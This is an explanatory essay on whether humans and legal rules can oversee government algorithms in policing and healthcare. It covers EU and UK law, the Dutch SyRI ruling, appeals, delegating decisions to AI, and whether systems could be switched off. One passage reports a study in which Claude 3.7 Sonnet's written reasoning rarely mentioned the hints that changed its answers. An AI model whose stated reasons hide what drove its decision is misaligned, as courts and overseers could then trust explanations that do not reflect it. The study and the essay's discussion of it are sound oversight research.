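Ben Green, who studies government algorithms, argues that laws requiring human oversight can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he surveyed 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly can't provide the oversight required of them. The policies then make a faulty system look safe and shift blame for its mistakes from the officials who bought it to the clerk who approved the result.

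*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment by Green and Yiling Chen that supports the first part of this argument. Participants judged defendants' case files with or without a risk score. The score did not make them more accurate, and in some conditions it increased racial disparities. The participants were not judges, so the result is weaker evidence about courts than the bail study.

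Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works, before a democratic body approves its use. This seems right for a national system, where one untested assumption about reviewers could affect millions of people. But the requirement might delay useful software, while an agency that makes poor decisions without an algorithm can continue without such approval. A fair rule would therefore also require evidence about how well existing officials make decisions.

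### What European law forbids

The European Union's AI Act has banned some uses of AI since February 2025. Police may not use it to predict that a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. They may still use it to support a human assessment based on verifiable facts linked to a crime, and to forecast where crime will happen. The Act also bans scoring people on their social behaviour if this leads to unfavourable treatment in an unrelated context. This ban could prevent a combined system from sending more patrols after people who miss medical appointments.

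The EU AI Act bans police from using live facial recognition in public places, except to find missing people and victims of certain crimes, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to locate suspects in listed serious crimes. National law must allow the use, and a court or independent authority must approve it. In an emergency, police can start first but must request approval within 24 hours.

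That ban does not cover searches of recorded footage. In 2025 Hungary banned Pride marches and allowed police to use facial recognition to identify people who attended. Whether this would break the AI Act depended partly on how soon after filming the software compared the faces.

The Act sets further duties for "high-risk" systems, which include many police systems and software that decides who can have public healthcare. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 delayed these duties until 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Once the duties apply, reviewers must be able to understand the system's limits, guard against automation bias, reject its output and stop it. Two qualified people must confirm a biometric match before anyone acts on it, but national or EU lawmakers who consider this check disproportionate can exempt the police from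 it. The Act does not cover systems used only for national security.

Since 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has given people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects. Exceptions apply if the person explicitly consents, a contract requires such a decision, or a law authorises it with safeguards. A separate directive on policing also lets national law authorise automated decisions, provided that the person affected can obtain human intervention.

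Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Computer Weekly quotes a warning that deference to software can turn an apparently human decision into an automated one "de facto". In 2023 the EU's highest court similarly held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. Article 22 might therefore still apply to a government that has a clerk approve every result. But a parliament can openly authorise the automated decision, so the article restrains officials more than legislators.

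### Britain's changed rules

Britain loosened its version of Article 22 in February 2026, when the relevant parts of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 took effect. Organisations can now generally let software make important decisions on its own, as long as they tell the people affected and let them comment, contest the result and obtain human intervention. Tighter limits still apply to decisions based on sensitive data, including health records and biometrics.

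The police can withhold those safeguards when necessary, for example to avoid obstructing an investigation, but a person must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable. The rules do not apply where a decision has "meaningful human involvement", and ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful if Parliament approves them. A government with a secure majority could therefore weaken the protection without changing the Act.

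The facial recognition proposals of November 2026 were not yet law in December. In *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (Home Office, 2026), the government concedes that existing rules form a "vast patchwork". It promises a legal code of practice, independent tests for bias, and a law limiting the cameras to places where officers believe wanted people could be present. That limit may exclude very few places, since an officer could honestly believe that a wanted person might be on almost any busy street.

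The new watchdog would advise on standards and recommend changes to ministers. In extreme cases it could take enforcement action that might lead a court to order a force to stop using the technology. It would have more power than the present biometrics commissioner, William Webster, who has no control over deployments and advises on a camera code that the home secretary owns. How well it protects people from domination will depend on who appoints and funds it, and on whether ministers can dismiss its head.

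### Separate databases and appeals

In February 2020, a court in The Hague struck down the law behind SyRI, a Dutch government system that combined records from several agencies to find people likely to commit welfare fraud. The court held that the law did not adequately protect private life, partly because outsiders could not check how the system worked. Campaign groups brought the case, so it did not depend on someone discovering that the software had flagged them.

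Agencies can keep their databases separate and still get the benefits of sharing data. Estonian agencies hold their own records and exchange specific facts through a network called X-Road, and residents can see many of the times officials looked at their data. Police could use such a network to learn that a man they had stopped has diabetes without seeing the rest of his medical file.

Removing names is a weaker form of separation because other details can still identify people. In 2000 Latanya Sweeney estimated that postcode, date of birth and sex were enough to identify 87 per cent of Americans, and Philippe Golle later estimated 63 per cent. Legal separation also fails if officials send records despite a ban, as they did with the Medicaid data.

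Appeals correct only the mistakes that people challenge. Suppose an insurer wrongly refuses 1,000 patients, 12 per cent appeal and 80 per cent of those win. That leaves 904 without their treatment. Automatic review by an outside body would reach more of them. People also can't challenge a decision they don't know about, and a woman whose cancer the software missed, or a driver whose journeys it searched, may never find out.

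An outside judge also has to be willing to disagree. For years the Dutch tax authority demanded that parents repay whole childcare allowances over small errors. The country's highest administrative court upheld this strict reading of the law until 2019, and later apologised. The parents could appeal, but this did not help them while the judges accepted the same harsh rule.

### Checking and revoking a delegation

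Legislatures have long delegated decisions to agencies that know more than they do but may drift from their purpose. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) takes conditions for delegating to AI from American administrative law. The paper is about rules for AI companies, but the conditions suit policing and medicine fairly well. A delegation should have a limited purpose and a clear principle to guide it, and some decisions may be too important to delegate. The AI should give its true reasons, consider the whole record and take account of comments from the people affected, who may know local facts it lacks.

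A court can check whether an agency followed these steps even when it can't judge the underlying science. For example, if a law let software approve spinal injections but not refuse them, a judge could determine whether the software had exceeded that authority or ignored a patient's scan.

The true reasons for an AI system's decision are the hardest to obtain. Caputo hopes that examining a model's internal workings and written reasoning could reveal more than people can learn about human officials. But in 2025, when Anthropic researchers gave the company's Claude 3.7 Sonnet hints that changed its answers, the model's written reasoning mentioned the hints only about a quarter of the time. A court might therefore read a sensible explanation that had little to do with the decision.

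Even thorough checking does not give a legislature a way to take the power back. The legislature could write an expiry date into the law, so that the system stopped unless members voted to continue it. But renewal can become routine, as in El Salvador, which has extended its state of emergency dozens of times. For members to be realistically able to refuse, the state would also need to own its data in a form other software could read, be able to end the contract, and employ people who could do the system's work.

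### Whether anyone could still switch it off

Police forces and cities have abandoned or paused several systems without much trouble. Los Angeles dropped PredPol, Amsterdam shut down its fraud detector, and Essex Police paused its cameras. In each case, officials still knew how to work without the software. A system that had replaced most of those officials would be harder to stop using, because fewer people would know how to do the work without it.

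Suppose a country employs 1,000 medical specialists, whose careers last 20 years, and trains 50 a year to replace those who retire. It then automates their work and stops training. After ten years, when 500 specialists remain, voters decide to switch the system off. Training takes five years, and the country starts 100 trainees every year. Only 250 of the original specialists are left when the first trainees qualify, and the total does not return to 1,000 until about 14 years after the vote. Voters had the legal right to switch off the system throughout, but doing so would have left many patients without care.

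The Polish colonoscopy study suggests that people who keep their jobs can also lose skills. *Investigating the Potential Effects of Medical AI Systems on Physician Autonomy* likewise treats deskilling as a long-term risk, although most of its small group of interviewees did not fear losing their autonomy.

In June 2024, criminals attacked the computers of Synnovis, which ran blood tests for several London hospitals, and the hospitals postponed more than 10,000 appointments. King's College Hospital later said that a long wait for a blood test result had contributed to a patient's death. The service was not an AI system, but a national AI system could fail in the same way. Ministers who expected such harm would hesitate to switch the system off, even if it was treating people unjustly.

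A health service could maintain its clinicians' skills by having them decide a random tenth of cases before seeing the software's answer. These patients would still benefit from the software afterwards, but the practice would cost money every year.

### What would show that the middle position works

A government could test its reviewers the way airports test baggage screeners. Airport X-ray machines sometimes add a picture of a weapon to the image of a passenger's bag to see whether the screener notices. The government could plant wrong recommendations among the real ones, stopping any planted error before it affected anybody. It could then publish how many of these errors reviewers caught and how long they spent on each case. The test would also remind reviewers that errors occur. The government should also count the correct recommendations that reviewers rejected, because a reviewer could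 catch every error by rejecting everything.

To test whether reviewers improve decisions overall, and not only whether they catch planted errors, researchers could randomly assign some low-risk cases to software alone and others to software with a reviewer, then compare the results. If adding a reviewer did not improve decisions, the case for keeping reviewers would rest on fairness to the person affected rather than accuracy, as in the arguments for a right to a human decision.

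Auditors could test the separation of police and hospital databases by sending hospitals improper police requests and counting the refusals. They could also check whether successful appeals changed the rule for everyone with the same problem, which did not happen in the early years of Robodebt. To test whether the system can be reversed, a region could turn it off for a week each year, with emergency cover ready, and measure delays and mistakes.

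The strongest evidence that legal limits protect freedom would be a government obeying a court or regulator that ordered it to stop using a system it wanted to keep. The Dutch government did so after the SyRI ruling, but SyRI was a single fraud detection system that the country could easily manage without. No court has yet had to stop a system that both the police and hospitals depended on.
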